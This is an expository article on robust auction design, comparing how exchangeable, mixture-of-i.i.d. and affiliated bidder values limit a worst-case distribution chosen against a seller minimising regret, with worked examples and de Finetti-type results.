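# Affiliated, exchangeable and mixture-of-i.i.d. values in auction design, and how each restricts a worst-case distribution

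## The seller, the bidders and the adversary

Auction theory studies how to sell something when the seller does not know what the buyers would pay. The standard model treats each bidder's value, the most that bidder would pay for the object, as random. The joint distribution describes how likely each combination of values is. In the classical theory, the seller knows this distribution and looks for the auction that earns the most on average. In robust auction design, a newer branch, the seller knows only that the distribution belongs to some class and wants an auction that does tolerably well even under the worst distribution in that class.

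How badly the seller can do under the worst distribution in a class depends on how the class allows bidders' values to be related. The simplest assumption is that values are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that they are drawn independently from the same distribution. Three looser assumptions allow dependence. Exchangeable values have a joint distribution that stays the same when the bidders swap names. Affiliated values are positively dependent in a strong sense. Roughly, a high value for one bidder makes high values for the others more likely. In a mixture of i.i.d. values, a distribution is first chosen at random, and every bidder's value is then drawn independently from it.

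### One object and n bidders

The seller has one indivisible object, worth nothing to her if she keeps it, and faces n bidders. Bidder i has a value vᵢ between 0 and 1. Values are private, meaning that each bidder knows his own exactly and nothing he could learn about the others would change it. A drilling lease is different because a rival's survey could change a bidder's estimate of how much oil there is. F is the joint distribution of all n values, and a marginal distribution describes one bidder's value alone. The highest value v⁽¹⁾ and the second-highest v⁽²⁾ matter most.

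The ceiling of 1 is only a choice of units. Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2022), in *On the Robustness of Second-Price Auctions in Prior-Independent Mechanism Design*, show that when values lie between 0 and b, prices and losses scale by b. They have in mind a seller launching a new product or auctioning fine art, who has almost no data but can get an expert to name a figure that no bidder's value would exceed. If the expert cautiously names too high a figure, performance degrades gradually with the error.

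In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The seller may set a reserve price p, the minimum she will accept. The highest bidder then wins only if he bids at least p, and he pays the larger of p and the second-highest bid. If the two bids are 0.9 and 0.6, the seller collects 0.6 without a reserve, 0.7 with a reserve of 0.7, and nothing with a reserve of 0.95, because the object goes unsold. She can also draw p at random from a distribution Φ after the bids are in. Her revenue is max(v⁽²⁾, p) when v⁽¹⁾ ≥ p and zero otherwise, and her expected revenue is the average of this amount over the values and p.

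That formula uses values, but the auction receives only bids, so the formula needs the bidders to bid their values. For each bidder, doing so is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the rivals do. Take a bidder with value v, fix everyone else's bids, and let m be the larger of the reserve and the highest rival bid. He wins and pays m if he bids above m, and he gets and pays nothing if he bids below it. His bid decides whether he buys at m but has no effect on m itself. He wants to buy when v is above m and would lose money by buying when v is below m, so bidding v gives him the better outcome in both cases. It also ensures that he never pays more than his value. The argument works for every possible reserve, so it also works when the seller draws the reserve at random.

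Anunrojwong and colleagues write a dominant-strategy mechanism as a pair of rules. For every list of reported values, one rule gives each bidder's chance of getting the object and the other gives his expected payment. The rules must satisfy three conditions for every list: no truthful bidder loses by taking part, no bidder gains by misreporting, and the chances add up to at most one. A great many mechanisms besides second-price auctions satisfy them. With a single bidder, they all amount to posting a price, possibly a random one. With two or more bidders, Anunrojwong and colleagues know of no comparably simple description, which is one reason proving that a particular auction is optimal among all of them takes work.

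### From one distribution to a class

Carroll (2018), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, illustrates the classical problem with two bidders whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Roger Myerson's 1981 analysis shows that a second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2 earns the highest expected revenue. With probability 1/4 both values exceed 1/2, and the winner pays the lower one, which then averages 2/3. With probability 1/2 exactly one value exceeds 1/2, and that bidder pays the reserve. Expected revenue is therefore 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12, compared with 1/3 without a reserve.

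The reserve of 1/2 comes from the uniform distribution, though. If both values were uniform between 0 and 0.4, the same auction would never sell anything. Dependence ties the auction even more closely to the assumed distribution. In Carroll's modified example, the two values are identical half the time, and the seller can extract every bidder's full value, but only by adding side bets on whether the two reports match. Few people would recognise this as an auction, and it works only if everyone's probabilities are exactly right.

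In a 1987 passage that opens *Robust Virtual Implementation* (Artemov, Kunimoto and Serrano, 2013), the economist Robert Wilson wrote that the rules of trade are presumably common knowledge, but one player's probability assessment about another's preferences is not. He expected progress to come from "successive reductions in the base of common knowledge" that game theory requires. His chapter *Game-theoretic analyses of trading processes* (online edition 2013) proposes research in that spirit on whether familiar trading rules, such as sealed-bid auctions with many buyers and sellers, remain efficient over a wide class of environments. Economists now call the request for "detail-free" mechanisms the Wilson doctrine.

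The request can apply to the bidders' beliefs about one another or to the seller's knowledge of the distribution. *Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2005) relaxes assumptions about what the players and the planner know in common, and lets the bidders' beliefs vary widely. In a dominant-strategy auction where each bidder's best bid is his value, those beliefs don't matter. But requiring dominant strategies leaves fewer auctions to choose from, and Carroll gives cases where a more sophisticated mechanism works under any beliefs and achieves what no dominant-strategy mechanism can. Truthful bidding also doesn't remove the seller's own ignorance of the distribution, which she still faces when choosing a reserve.

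Brooks and Du (2025), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, see no reason to favour the popular assumption of independent values on grounds of realism, and think exact independence would be an extraordinary coincidence. They value the independent model because the auctions derived from it tend to work passably in other settings. A seller who wants a guarantee cannot rely on that tendency, and has to say which kinds of dependence she is guarding against.

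### A game in which the adversary moves second

Robust design turns the seller's problem into a game. The seller first commits to a mechanism. An imagined opponent, usually called Nature, then sees the mechanism and picks the distribution in the class that is worst for the seller. Because Nature moves second, it can exploit any feature of the auction that works only for some distributions in the class. If Nature moved first, the seller would build the best auction for the distribution in front of her, and the classical theory would apply.

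"Worst" needs a yardstick, and the obvious one is money. The revenue guarantee of a mechanism is its lowest expected revenue over the class. Here it is useless: if the seller knows only that values lie between 0 and 1, Nature makes every value 0 and every auction earns nothing. Carroll gives this as the reason for moving to regret when the seller knows only the range. Regret is the expected highest value minus the expected revenue,

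Regret(m, F) = E[v⁽¹⁾] − E[revenue of m],

where m is the mechanism and both averages are under F. When every value is 0 there is nothing to lose and the regret is 0, so Nature must now pick a distribution in which there is money on the table and the mechanism fails to collect it. The worst-case regret of m is its largest regret over the class. Minimax regret is the smallest worst-case regret that any dominant-strategy mechanism can achieve.

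E[v⁽¹⁾] is the first-best benchmark, the expected revenue of a seller who knows every value. One could instead measure regret against the second-best benchmark, the best expected revenue of a seller who knows only the distribution. In the uniform example the first is 2/3 and the second 5/12, so even the optimal auction has a regret of 1/4 against the first-best benchmark and 0 against the second-best. The robust seller's first-best regret therefore includes losses from not knowing the distribution and from not knowing the bidders' values. Anunrojwong and colleagues choose the first-best benchmark partly because it is easy to compute from the bids, and partly because the second-best benchmark leads to a much harder problem when values are i.i.d.

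The choice of yardstick changes the recommended auction, sometimes drastically. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, compares three of them for a single buyer whose value lies between 1 and some ceiling h, the third being the ratio of the mechanism's revenue to the best revenue for the distribution. Putting h = 10 into his formulas gives:

| Pricing rule | Lowest revenue | Lowest ratio | Largest regret |
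|---|---|---|---|
| Best revenue guarantee: always charge 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 9 |
| Best ratio: random price from 1 to 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 6.97 |
| Least regret: random price from 3.68 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.68 |

A seller who wants a sure income charges the lowest possible value and gives up nine-tenths of the value of a buyer at the top of the range. The regret-minimising seller never sells to a buyer whose value is below 3.68, because missing that sale adds little regret. Hartline prefers the ratio to regret for computer-science applications, where values often have no natural upper bound h, because regret grows without limit as h does. When the seller does know an upper bound, regret is a sensible measure of the revenue she loses through ignorance.

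The prices in the table are random because randomising lowers the seller's worst-case regret. Suppose again that there is one buyer, with a value between 0 and 1. If the seller posts a fixed price r, Nature's best reply is either a value just under r, which gives a regret of almost r, or a value of 1, which gives 1 − r. The seller's best fixed price is therefore 1/2, with a worst-case regret of 1/2. Now suppose she posts 4/9 or 2/3 with equal probability. If the value is just under 4/9, the buyer never buys and her regret is almost 4/9. If it is just under 2/3, the buyer buys only at 4/9, so her regret is almost 2/3 − 2/9 = 4/9. If it is 1, the buyer always buys, at an average price of 5/9, and her regret is 4/9. Every other value gives a lower regret. The regret under a distribution is the average of the regrets at its values, so no distribution gives more than 4/9, or about 0.444. Randomising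 over a whole interval of prices can lower the worst-case regret to 1/e, about 0.368, which is the minimum.

With several bidders, Nature's options depend on the class of distributions. A mechanism's worst-case regret over a larger class is at least as high as over a smaller class inside it, because Nature can still choose any distribution in the smaller one. Since this holds for every mechanism, enlarging the class cannot lower minimax regret. The affiliated, exchangeable and mixture-of-i.i.d. classes all contain every i.i.d. distribution, so none of them can give the seller a lower minimax regret than the i.i.d. class. Whether they give her a higher one is less obvious, since Nature may gain nothing from the extra distributions.

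### Two bidders with values of 0 or 1

A small example shows the effect of dependence by itself. Two bidders each have value 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. These marginals are fixed, and only the dependence between the two values varies. In case (a) the values are independent. In case (b) they are always equal. In case (c) they always differ.

| Case | Average highest value | Revenue, no reserve | Regret, no reserve | Revenue, reserve 1 | Regret, reserve 1 |
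|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) independent | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0 |
| (b) always equal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (c) always opposite | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Without a reserve, the seller collects the lower of the two values, which is 1 only when both values are 1. That happens a quarter of the time in case (a), half the time in (b) and never in (c). A seller who knew each bidder's marginal distribution exactly, but nothing about how the values were related, could not tell whether to expect revenue of 1/2 or 0.

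With two bidders, the highest and second-highest values always add up to v₁ + v₂, so their averages add up to the sum of the two means, here 1, however the values depend on each other. Any dependence that lowers the no-reserve revenue therefore raises the benchmark by the same amount, and the regret rises by twice that amount. Opposite values give the lowest revenue and the highest benchmark, because in every draw one bidder has value 1 and the other has value 0.

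A reserve of 1 reverses the ranking. The seller collects 1 whenever at least one bidder has value 1, so she earns most in case (c) and has no regret in any of the three cases. If Nature could choose only among these distributions, the seller would set that reserve and minimax regret would be 0. But the reserve relies on her knowing that no value lies strictly between 0 and 1. If Nature gives both bidders a value of 0.99 for certain, the auction never sells and the regret is 0.99. Constant values are degenerately i.i.d., so none of the dependence assumptions rules out this distribution.

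Cases (a) and (b) satisfy all three models of dependence. The independent values in (a) are the simplest example of each. The equal values in (b) are exchangeable and affiliated. They are also a mixture of i.i.d. values, in which a coin picks either the distribution that always gives 0 or the one that always gives 1, and both bidders then draw from it. Case (c) is exchangeable, since swapping the bidders' names changes nothing. It is not affiliated, because a high value for one bidder means a low one for the other. It is also not a mixture of i.i.d. values because, as Anunrojwong and colleagues explain, the covariance between two bidders' values in such a mixture is never negative, but in (c) it is −1/4.

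The three cases differ only in q, the probability that both values are 1. The marginals force both values to be 0 with probability q as well, and q can be anything from 0 (always opposite) through 1/4 (independent) to 1/2 (always equal). The covariance is q − 1/4, and the regret of the no-reserve auction is 1 − 2q. Exchangeability allows every q in this range. A mixture of i.i.d. values requires q to be at least 1/4, and every such q can be produced by setting both bidders' probability of having value 1 to either 1/2 + s or 1/2 − s, with equal chance, where s² = q − 1/4. Affiliation allows the same values of q. A seller who knows these marginals and sets no reserve therefore faces a regret of up to 1 if she assumes only exchangeability. Under either of the other two assumptions her regret is at most 1/2, which occurs when the values are independent.

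## Exchangeable values and mixtures of i.i.d. values, 1930s to 1980

In the example with values of 0 and 1, a seller who assumed only exchangeability faced up to twice the regret of one who assumed a mixture of i.i.d. values. The difference came from negative correlation, which mixtures rule out but exchangeability permits, down to a lower limit that depends on the number of bidders. Statisticians worked out how the two assumptions are related between the 1930s and 1980, long before anyone used them to restrict the worst-case distribution in an auction.

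### Exchangeability is symmetry

Reordering the bidders leaves an exchangeable distribution unchanged, so all bidders have the same marginal distribution and every pair has the same correlation, written ρ below. The assumption suits a seller who cannot tell the bidders apart. Assigning the bidders' names at random makes any joint distribution exchangeable, even an asymmetric one.

If someone writes n values on n cards, shuffles them and deals one to each bidder, the resulting values are exchangeable. They are still exchangeable if the person first picks the list of values at random. Every exchangeable distribution arises this way, because symmetry makes all orderings of a given list equally likely. Exchangeability therefore requires a fair shuffle but places no restriction on the list, which could contain n similar values or one high value and n − 1 zeros.

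If the list has a single 1 and n − 1 zeros, exactly one bidder, chosen at random, has value 1. Each value has mean 1/n and variance (n − 1)/n². The product of two bidders' values is always 0, so their covariance is −1/n² and their correlation is −1/(n − 1). With five bidders, the correlation is −1/4.

No exchangeable distribution has a lower correlation. If each value has variance σ² > 0, the variance of the total is

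Var(v₁ + … + vₙ) = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ² = nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The variance of the total cannot be negative, so ρ ≥ −1/(n − 1), with equality exactly when the total is constant. Whether it can be constant depends on the marginal distribution, a question that *Joint mixability and notions of negative dependence* (2022) studies in general. Three bidders who each have value 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 cannot reach the lower bound of −1/2, because their total is a whole number with mean 3/2 and so must vary. Its variance is smallest when it is 1 or 2 with equal probability. That variance is 1/4, which gives a correlation of −1/3.

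The floor on the correlation rises towards 0 as bidders are added, but a correlation near 0 does not guarantee revenue close to what independent values would give. If one of 101 bidders, chosen uniformly at random, has value 1 and the rest have value 0, the correlation is only −0.01. A second-price auction without a reserve then always earns 0, because the second-highest value is 0. If the 101 values were instead independent, each equal to 1 with probability 1/101 and otherwise 0, the auction would earn about 0.26 on average.

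### Mixtures of i.i.d. values

A joint distribution F is a mixture of i.i.d. distributions if there is a probability measure μ on the set of distributions G over [0, 1] such that

F(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∫ G(v₁) G(v₂) ⋯ G(vₙ) dμ(G).

F(v₁, …, vₙ) is the probability that each bidder i's value is at most vᵢ, and μ is the probability distribution from which G is drawn. Reordering the bidders only reorders the factors in the product G(v₁)⋯G(vₙ), so every mixture is exchangeable.

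Anunrojwong and colleagues interpret the hidden G as an unknown state of the world. Suppose a market is equally likely to be strong, with values uniform between 0.4 and 1, or weak, with values uniform between 0 and 0.6. To a seller who does not know the state, the values are dependent, because a high bid from one bidder makes it more likely that the market is strong and that the other bidders' values are high. If she knew the state, she would learn nothing about the other bidders' values from that bid.

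The covariance follows from this two-step structure. Let m(G) be the mean of G. Given G, two bidders' values are independent with the same mean, so their product averages m(G)². Averaging over G as well gives

Cov(vᵢ, vⱼ) = E[m(G)²] − (E[m(G)])² = Var(m(G)) ≥ 0.

The covariance between two bidders' values therefore equals the variance of the mean value across market states. In the example the state means are 0.7 and 0.3, so the covariance is 0.04. The variance within each state is 0.03, so the total variance is 0.07 and the correlation is 4/7.

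The same calculation works for any function of a bidder's value. Applied to the function that equals 1 when a value exceeds p and 0 otherwise, it shows that two bidders' values both exceed p at least as often as they would if they were independent with the same marginals. This holds for every p, so it is a much stronger condition than non-negative covariance. Zero covariance does not imply independence, however. If every bidder's value is 0.5 in a calm market, and each is 0 or 1 on a separate fair coin flip in a volatile one, the mean is 0.5 in both states and the covariance is 0, but a single bid of 0.5 reveals that all the other values are also 0.5.

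The market state need not be something anyone could observe. Mai (2019), in *The infinite extendibility problem for exchangeable real-valued random vectors*, points out that the definition requires only that some two-step construction reproduce the joint distribution, regardless of how the values actually arose. With a fixed number of bidders, there may be several such constructions. Suppose each bidder has value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. In one construction, p is 1/4 or 3/4 with equal chance. In another, p is 0 with probability 1/8, 1 with probability 1/8, and 1/2 otherwise. The two constructions give identical joint distributions for two or three bidders, but the distributions differ once there is a fourth.

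Mai shows that normally distributed values are a mixture of i.i.d. values if they have a common mean μ, a common variance σ² and a common non-negative correlation ρ. Bidder i's value can then be written as μ + σ(√ρ M + √(1 − ρ) Mᵢ), where M is a standard normal shock to the whole market and Mᵢ is an independent standard normal shock to bidder i alone. Outside the normal family, non-negative correlation is not enough, as examples below show.

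### De Finetti's theorem

Kerns and Székely (2006), in *Definetti's Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, credit Haag with what seems to be the first discussion of infinite exchangeable sequences. Not long afterwards the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti introduced the idea independently and proved the theorem that carries his name. An infinite sequence of values is exchangeable if and only if it is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences. For values of 0 and 1 this means that there is a single probability measure μ on [0, 1] such that, for every n, any particular list of n values containing s ones has probability

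∫ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dμ(p).

De Finetti himself extended the result from 0/1 values to real numbers, and Hewitt and Savage later took it to much more general spaces.

The theorem implies that a seller who can imagine an unlimited supply of further bidders, and who regards all of them as interchangeable, is committed to the mixture model, even if she has never thought about hidden market states. The values of an infinite exchangeable sequence must satisfy ρ ≥ −1/(N − 1) for every N, so ρ cannot be negative, which is also true in the mixture model.

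The theorem fails for real auctions, which have finitely many bidders. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, give the standard counterexample, which they attribute to Persi Diaconis. One of two bidders always has value 1 and the other has value 0. If this were a mixture, the chance that both have value 1 would be ∫ p² dμ(p). That chance is 0, so p would have to be 0 with certainty. The chance that both have value 0, ∫ (1 − p)² dμ(p), is also 0, so p would have to be 1 with certainty, which is a contradiction.

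Kerns and Székely prove that the integral formula still holds for every finite exchangeable distribution if μ may put negative weight on some distributions. For the always-opposite pair, the formula works with weight 2 on p = 1/2 and weight −1/2 on each of p = 0 and p = 1. Both bidders then have value 1 with probability 2 × 1/4 − 1/2 = 0, which is correct because their values always differ. The seller cannot interpret these weights as beliefs about the market, since no market state can have probability −1/2.

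### Bidders from a larger pool

There are many cases between a fixed group of n bidders and an unlimited supply. Suppose ten firms are licensed to bid and three of them do. If the seller regards all ten as interchangeable, the three values are the first three of ten exchangeable values. Konstantopoulos and Yuan (2015), in *On the extendibility of finitely exchangeable probability measures*, call a distribution of n values N-extendible if it is the distribution of the first n of N exchangeable values. When N = n, this is the same as exchangeability. The class shrinks as N grows, and the distributions that extend to an infinite exchangeable sequence are exactly the mixtures of i.i.d. values.

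Some exchangeable distributions cannot be extended by even one bidder. Konstantopoulos and Yuan give the example of a deck of n different cards dealt to n people. If there were an extra person, any n of the n + 1 people would have to hold all n different cards. But with n + 1 people and only n kinds of card, two people must hold the same kind, so any group of n that includes both of them is missing a kind. The always-opposite pair is the case n = 2.

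Extendibility raises the lowest possible correlation from −1/(n − 1) to −1/(N − 1), so for three firms out of ten it is −1/9 instead of −1/2. In the earlier example of two bidders who each have value 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, the highest regret of the auction without a reserve was 1 under exchangeability alone and 1/2 for mixtures. It is 2/3 if the seller assumes a pool of four, 5/9 with a pool of ten and about 0.505 with a pool of 100. In each case the worst distribution comes from drawing two values without replacement from a pool that is half 1s and half 0s.

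Carlier, Friesecke and Vögler (2021), in *Convex geometry of finite exchangeable laws and de Finetti style representation*, show that a distribution of n values is N-extendible exactly when it comes from that dealing procedure, which chooses a list of N cards, possibly at random, and deals n of them without replacement. A mixture of i.i.d. values differs only in that the dealer puts each card back before dealing the next. The same card can then come up twice, and, given the list, the values are independent draws from the distribution written on the cards.

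This gives a bound on how far an extendible distribution can be from a mixture. Given that no card repeats, cards dealt with replacement have the same distribution as cards dealt without it. When cards are dealt with replacement, each of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs of bidders gets the same card with probability 1/N, so the chance of any repeat is at most k(k − 1)/(2N). The probability of any event therefore differs by at most this much between the k bidders' true distribution and the mixture. Diaconis and Freedman (1980) proved this bound in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, where they state it as k(k − 1)/N because they measure distance as twice the largest gap in probability. They also showed that the rate cannot be improved in general. As N grows without limit, the gap goes to 0, which gives de Finetti's theorem.

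For five bidders from a pool of 1,000, the gap is at most 20/2,000, or 0.01. The regret of a second-price auction is between 0 and 1 for every list of values, so replacing the true distribution with the nearby mixture changes expected regret by at most 0.01. With a pool of 100, the bound is 0.10.

Kerns and Székely find the bound of little use for groups of even moderate size. If the correlation is −0.01, the pool can hold at most about 100 bidders, because a larger pool cannot have a correlation that negative. For 12 bidders from a pool of 100, the chance of a repeated card is already almost 0.50. Diaconis and Freedman's other bound is tighter when values can take only a few levels, because drawing the same card twice matters less when many cards carry the same number. With c levels, the gap is at most ck/N, which is 0.24 for 12 bidders with values of 0 or 1. That is still a large error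 for a seller who wants a guarantee, though the true distance to the nearest mixture may be much smaller.

### Testing whether a distribution is a mixture

With two bidders and finitely many possible values there is a direct test. Write the joint distribution as a square matrix P whose entry in row a and column b is the probability that bidder 1 has value a and bidder 2 has value b. If P is a mixture, the hidden state determines a list f of probabilities, one for each possible value. Given the state, the bidders are independent, so their matrix is the product f fᵀ, whose entries are the pairwise products of the numbers in f. Averaging over states gives P = E[f fᵀ]. For any list of numbers x, then,

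xᵀPx = E[(x · f)²] ≥ 0.

A symmetric matrix with this property is called positive semidefinite. If we assign any positive or negative score to each possible value, the product of the two bidders' scores in a mixture is never negative on average.

For the always-opposite pair, P has 0 on the diagonal and 1/2 off it. If a value of 1 is scored as +1 and a value of 0 as −1, the product of the two scores is always −1, so the pair is not a mixture. Equivalently, P is not positive semidefinite, because its determinant is −1/4. If both bidders have value 1 with probability q and both have value 0 with probability q, the test requires q² ≥ (1/2 − q)², or q ≥ 1/4. This is the same threshold that separated mixtures from other exchangeable distributions in the earlier example.

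The test also rules out some distributions with positive correlation. Suppose the possible values are 0, 1/2 and 1. Both bidders have 0 with probability 1/4, and both have 1 with probability 1/4. Otherwise one has 1/2 and the other has 0 or 1, and each of these four arrangements has probability 1/8. The correlation is 2/3, but the bidders never both have 1/2. Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2013), in *Exchangeable Equilibria, Part I*, a paper on games whose players respond in the same way to a hidden signal, show why a mixture of i.i.d. values cannot produce this distribution. If two independent draws from G can never both equal 1/2, then G gives 1/2 zero probability. In a mixture, this must hold in every state, so the value 1/2 would never occur.

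Stein and colleagues report, from earlier work on matrices, that passing the test proves P is a mixture only when there are at most four possible values. With five or more values, some symmetric matrices of probabilities are positive semidefinite but are not averages of products f fᵀ.

With three or more bidders, the values of every pair can be a mixture of i.i.d. values even when the values of the whole group are not. For example, if three bidders have values of 0 or 1, the number of ones is always 0 or 2, and the four possible lists are equally likely, then any two bidders' values are independent. If all three values were a mixture of i.i.d. values, their zero covariance would require the probability of a 1 to be 1/2 in every state. All three bidders would then have value 1 with probability 1/8, but this never happens.

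For any number of bidders with 0/1 values, *Finite Partially Exchangeable Laws are Signed Mixtures of Product Laws* (2016) shows that an exchangeable distribution is a mixture of i.i.d. distributions exactly when two matrices built from the joint distribution are positive semidefinite. This condition becomes much harder to satisfy as bidders are added. A uniformly random exchangeable distribution of 0/1 values is a mixture with probability 2/3 for two bidders, 3/10 for three and about 9% for four, and the probability tends to 0 as the number of bidders grows. This is compatible with Diaconis and Freedman's bound, which concerns a few bidders out of a large pool, because the distribution of the whole pool can be far from any mixture even when every small group within it is close to one.

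## Affiliated values, 1960s to 1982, and how they differ from mixtures

Bidders in a mixture have positively correlated values because they all draw from the same hidden distribution. Affiliation is a form of positive dependence defined by a condition on the joint probabilities, without any hidden state. It became the standard assumption in auction theory after 1982, but statisticians already knew it under another name.

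The idea grew out of total positivity, the subject of a 1968 book by the mathematician Samuel Karlin. A function K(x, y) is totally positive of order 2 if, whenever x < x′ and y < y′,

K(x, y)K(x′, y′) ≥ K(x, y′)K(x′, y).

The left side minus the right side is a 2×2 determinant, and higher orders of total positivity put the same condition on larger determinants. Karlin and Rinott (1980), in *Classes of orderings of measures and related correlation inequalities*, studied the order-2 condition for functions of any number of variables. Their examples include independent variables and the characteristic roots of random matrices. Statisticians call the condition multivariate total positivity of order 2, or MTP2, and physicists call it the FKG inequality, after a theorem by Fortuin, Kasteleyn and Ginibre.

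Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, brought the condition to auctions and called it affiliation. They had in mind sales such as that of a painting, where a bidder who finds it very beautiful expects others to admire it too. Independent values rule this out. The affiliated variables in their model can be bidders' estimates of something none of them knows for certain, such as a resale price, or, with private values, the bidders' own values.

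### The definition

Milgrom and Weber's general definition uses two kinds of set. A set of value lists is increasing if raising any value in one of its lists never takes the list out of the set. "Bidder 1's value is at least 0.7" describes an increasing set, and so does "at least two values exceed 0.5". For two lists v and w, let v ∧ w be the list that takes the smaller value for each bidder and v ∨ w the list that takes the larger. If v = (0.2, 0.9) and w = (0.6, 0.3), these are (0.2, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.9). A set is a sublattice if it contains v ∧ w and v ∨ w whenever it contains v and w. Values are affiliated if

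P(A and B | S) ≥ P(A | S) × P(B | S)

for all increasing sets A and B and every sublattice S. Even for someone who already knows that the values lie in S, one piece of good news about them never makes another less likely.

The definition must condition only on sublattices, because even independent values would fail it if it allowed conditioning on every set. Suppose two bidders' values are independent fair coin flips between 0 and 1, and someone reveals that the values differ. Then a 1 for one bidder guarantees a 0 for the other. The definition doesn't condition on the set {(0, 1), (1, 0)}, which is not a sublattice because it lacks (0, 0) and (1, 1).

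Suppose each of two bidders has either a low value L or a high value H, and write p(L, H) for the probability that bidder 1's is low and bidder 2's is high. Let A be the event that bidder 1's value is high, B the event that bidder 2's is high, and S the set of all lists. The definition then requires

p(H, H) ≥ [p(H, H) + p(H, L)] × [p(H, H) + p(L, H)].

The four probabilities add up to 1, so multiplying the left side by their sum changes nothing. Cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves

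p(H, H) p(L, L) ≥ p(H, L) p(L, H).

If both values are low with probability 0.4, both are high with probability 0.3, and each mixed case has probability 0.15, the left side of the affiliation inequality is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and the right side is 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. The odds that a bidder's value is high are then 2 to 1 when the rival's value is high and 3 to 8 when it is low.

The same algebra works for longer lists and more values. Any two lists v and w, together with v ∧ w and v ∨ w, make up a sublattice. Treating those four lists like the four cases above gives the affiliation inequality,

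f(v) f(w) ≤ f(v ∧ w) f(v ∨ w),

where f(v) is the probability of the list v. When values have a density, f is that density, and each single list has probability zero. Milgrom and Weber therefore put a small cube around each of the four lists and let the cubes shrink. They also prove, by induction on the number of variables, that the inequality implies the condition on sets. The set definition is still useful when there is no joint density, for example when two bidders' values are always equal and uniform between 0 and 1. Those values are affiliated because, along the line v₁ = v₂, one of any two increasing sets always contains the other.

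For a smooth, strictly positive density f, affiliation means that ∂² ln f / ∂vᵢ∂vⱼ ≥ 0 for every pair of bidders. More generally, Karlin and Rinott showed that if f is positive throughout a box of possible values, it is enough to check two bidders at a time while holding the others' values fixed. With ten bidders and two possible values, this requires checking 11,520 inequalities, or only nine if the distribution is also exchangeable. For n bidders, the exchangeable case requires uₖ² ≤ uₖ₋₁uₖ₊₁ for k from 1 to n − 1, where uₖ is the probability of one particular list with k high values.

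Checking affiliation two bidders at a time, with the other values held fixed, can miss a violation when some lists of values have probability zero. Suppose three bidders' values are (1, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1) with equal chance. Every pairwise inequality is then 0 ≤ 0, even though bidder 3's value is always the opposite of the other two. The full inequality fails because (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) never occur.

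Affiliated values need not be exchangeable. If bidder 1's value is uniform and every other bidder's value is always 0, the values are independent and therefore affiliated, but they are not exchangeable. Mixtures of i.i.d. values are always exchangeable, so comparing them with affiliated values makes sense only when the affiliated values are also exchangeable.

### Increasing functions and conditional expectations

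If v₁, …, vₙ are affiliated and g₁, …, gₙ are increasing functions, then g₁(v₁), …, gₙ(vₙ) are also affiliated. Each function preserves order, so it maps the smaller of two values to the smaller of the two results. The lists of values that the functions map into an increasing set therefore form an increasing set themselves, and the same holds for sublattices. Applying the definition of affiliation to these original sets proves the result.

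In auctions, the most useful choice of gᵢ equals 1 when bidder i's value exceeds a price p and 0 otherwise. These indicators are then affiliated for every p.

Increasing functions of affiliated values are affiliated if each function acts on a single bidder's value, but may not be if a function combines several values. Suppose v₁ is 0 or 1 and v₂ is 0 or 2, each with equal chance and independently. Then v₁ and v₁ + v₂ both increase with the values, but they are not affiliated. The pairs (0, 2) and (1, 1) each have probability 1/4, so affiliation would require their componentwise minimum, (0, 1), to have positive probability, and it never occurs.

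Affiliation also makes conditional expectations rise. If H is an increasing function of all the values, then

E[H(v₁, …, vₙ) | v₁ = x₁, …, vₖ = xₖ]

never falls when any of the known values x₁, …, xₖ rises. To see why with two bidders, compare x < x′ as values for bidder 1. By the affiliation inequality, the ratio f(y | x′)/f(y | x) rises with bidder 2's value y. Its average under f(y | x) is 1, so it is at most 1 for low y and at least 1 for high y. Going from x to x′ therefore moves probability from low values of y to high ones, which raises the average of any increasing function. In the 2×2 example, a bidder with a low value gives his rival a 3/11 chance of having a high one, and a bidder with a high value gives a 2/3 chance.

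Milgrom and Weber also prove that values remain affiliated when a bidder is dropped. If the distribution is symmetric as well, they show that a bidder's own value is affiliated with the highest rival value, the second-highest rival value and so on. A bidder with a higher value therefore expects stiffer competition, and Milgrom and Weber's revenue rankings of the common auction formats depend on this.

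### Weaker kinds of positive dependence

Statisticians had several weaker conditions by the late 1960s. In the table each condition implies the ones above it.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Non-negative correlation | the covariance of v₁ and v₂ is at least 0 |
| Positive quadrant dependence | P(v₁ > s and v₂ > t) ≥ P(v₁ > s) × P(v₂ > t) for all s and t |
| Association | any two increasing functions of the whole list of values have non-negative covariance |
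| Affiliation | association still holds after conditioning on any sublattice |

None of the implications can be reversed, even for two exchangeable bidders. Suppose both values are 1 with probability 1/4, and otherwise one is 0 and the other 0.1, with each bidder equally likely to have the higher value. The correlation is 0.98. Both bidders would accept a price of 0.1 with probability 1/4, but if their values were independent with the same marginals, the probability would be 25/64, or about 39%. The values are therefore positively correlated but not positively quadrant dependent.

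The following distribution of two values is positively quadrant dependent but not associated. Both values are 0 with probability 7/16, both are 1/2 with probability 6/16, and both are 1 with probability 1/16. With the remaining probability of 2/16, one value is 0 and the other is 1. Both values are at least 1/2 with probability 7/16, but if the seller learns that the highest value is 1, that probability falls to 1/3. Under association, learning that the highest value is 1 could not make it less likely that the second-highest is at least 1/2.

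The earlier example with values of 0, 1/2 and 1, in which two bidders never both have 1/2, is associated but not affiliated. The pairs of values in which neither exceeds 1/2 form a sublattice, and within it, if one bidder has 1/2, the other must have 0.

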